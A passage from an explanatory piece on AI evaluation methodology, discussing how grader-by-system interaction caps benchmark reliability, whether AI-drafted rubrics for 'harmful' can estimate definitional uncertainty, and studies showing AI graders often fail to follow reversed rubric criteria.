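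The theory also shows when collecting more answers is pointless. The calm chatbot and the alarming one illustrate an interaction between chatbots and graders, because the grader's mistakes favour one of them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, considers what happens when a single grader scores an unlimited number of questions. The reliability of the comparison approaches

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sg²),

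where σ_s² is the variance between the AI systems' scores and σ_sg² is the variance from graders favouring different systems. If these are 3 and 2, reliability can't rise above 0.6 without more graders or a better method of grading. Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.60 for one popular benchmark, MT-Bench, using nine graders, and 0.80 using only the six most current ones. The laboratory therefore has to decide which graders are acceptable as well as which definitions.

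Even with this analysis, researchers still need the experts. Under the middle definition, the three graders' average is 20 per cent, while the experts' figure is 15. If all three graders react to an alarming tone, adding more graders like them will make the wrong score look more certain. Messing accepts that researchers need outside evidence to tell whether graders are correct and whether the test covers the whole construct.

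### Could AI draft the definitions?

The policy's authors needed some effort to find three acceptable definitions. *The Measurement Revolution?* points out that researchers can now easily get many plausible rubrics for one concept from an AI model, each with a slightly different boundary. The paper treats choosing among these rubrics as choosing among constructs, rather than among ways of measuring one construct.

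Suppose the laboratory asks a model for 50 rubrics for "harmful", and the resulting scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. That 3 should not replace the 5.2 in the budget, because the drafts, however many the laboratory requests, are not a random sample of the acceptable definitions. The model may write 50 versions of the most common reading and none that requires evidence of the user's intentions, which would make the spread too small. It may also include rubrics that the policy's authors would reject, such as one that counts rudeness, which could make the spread too large.

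The grader may also fail to follow the drafts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a 2026 test with 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers reversed a criterion in the rubric and left the answer unchanged. The AI grader should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so for only 16.8 per cent of the answers written by one model and 32.2 per cent of those written by another. With such a grader, very different definitions could produce similar scores, and the laboratory would underestimate the definitional uncertainty.

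A smaller spread in scores is not always an improvement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made AI graders agree more with one another, but no more with people. The clearer wording may have settled ambiguous cases differently than people would have.

The drafts are more useful for finding gaps in a definition than for estimating its uncertainty. If 30 of the 50 rubrics count the answer about household cleaners as harmful and 20 don't, the laboratory can ask the policy writers whether that answer should count. The writers can also accept or reject each draft before the grader uses it. If experts then check the scores under the accepted drafts, the lowest and highest scores show how far the result can move among those definitions. The full range could still be wider, because the model and the writers may have missed some reasonable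 definitions.
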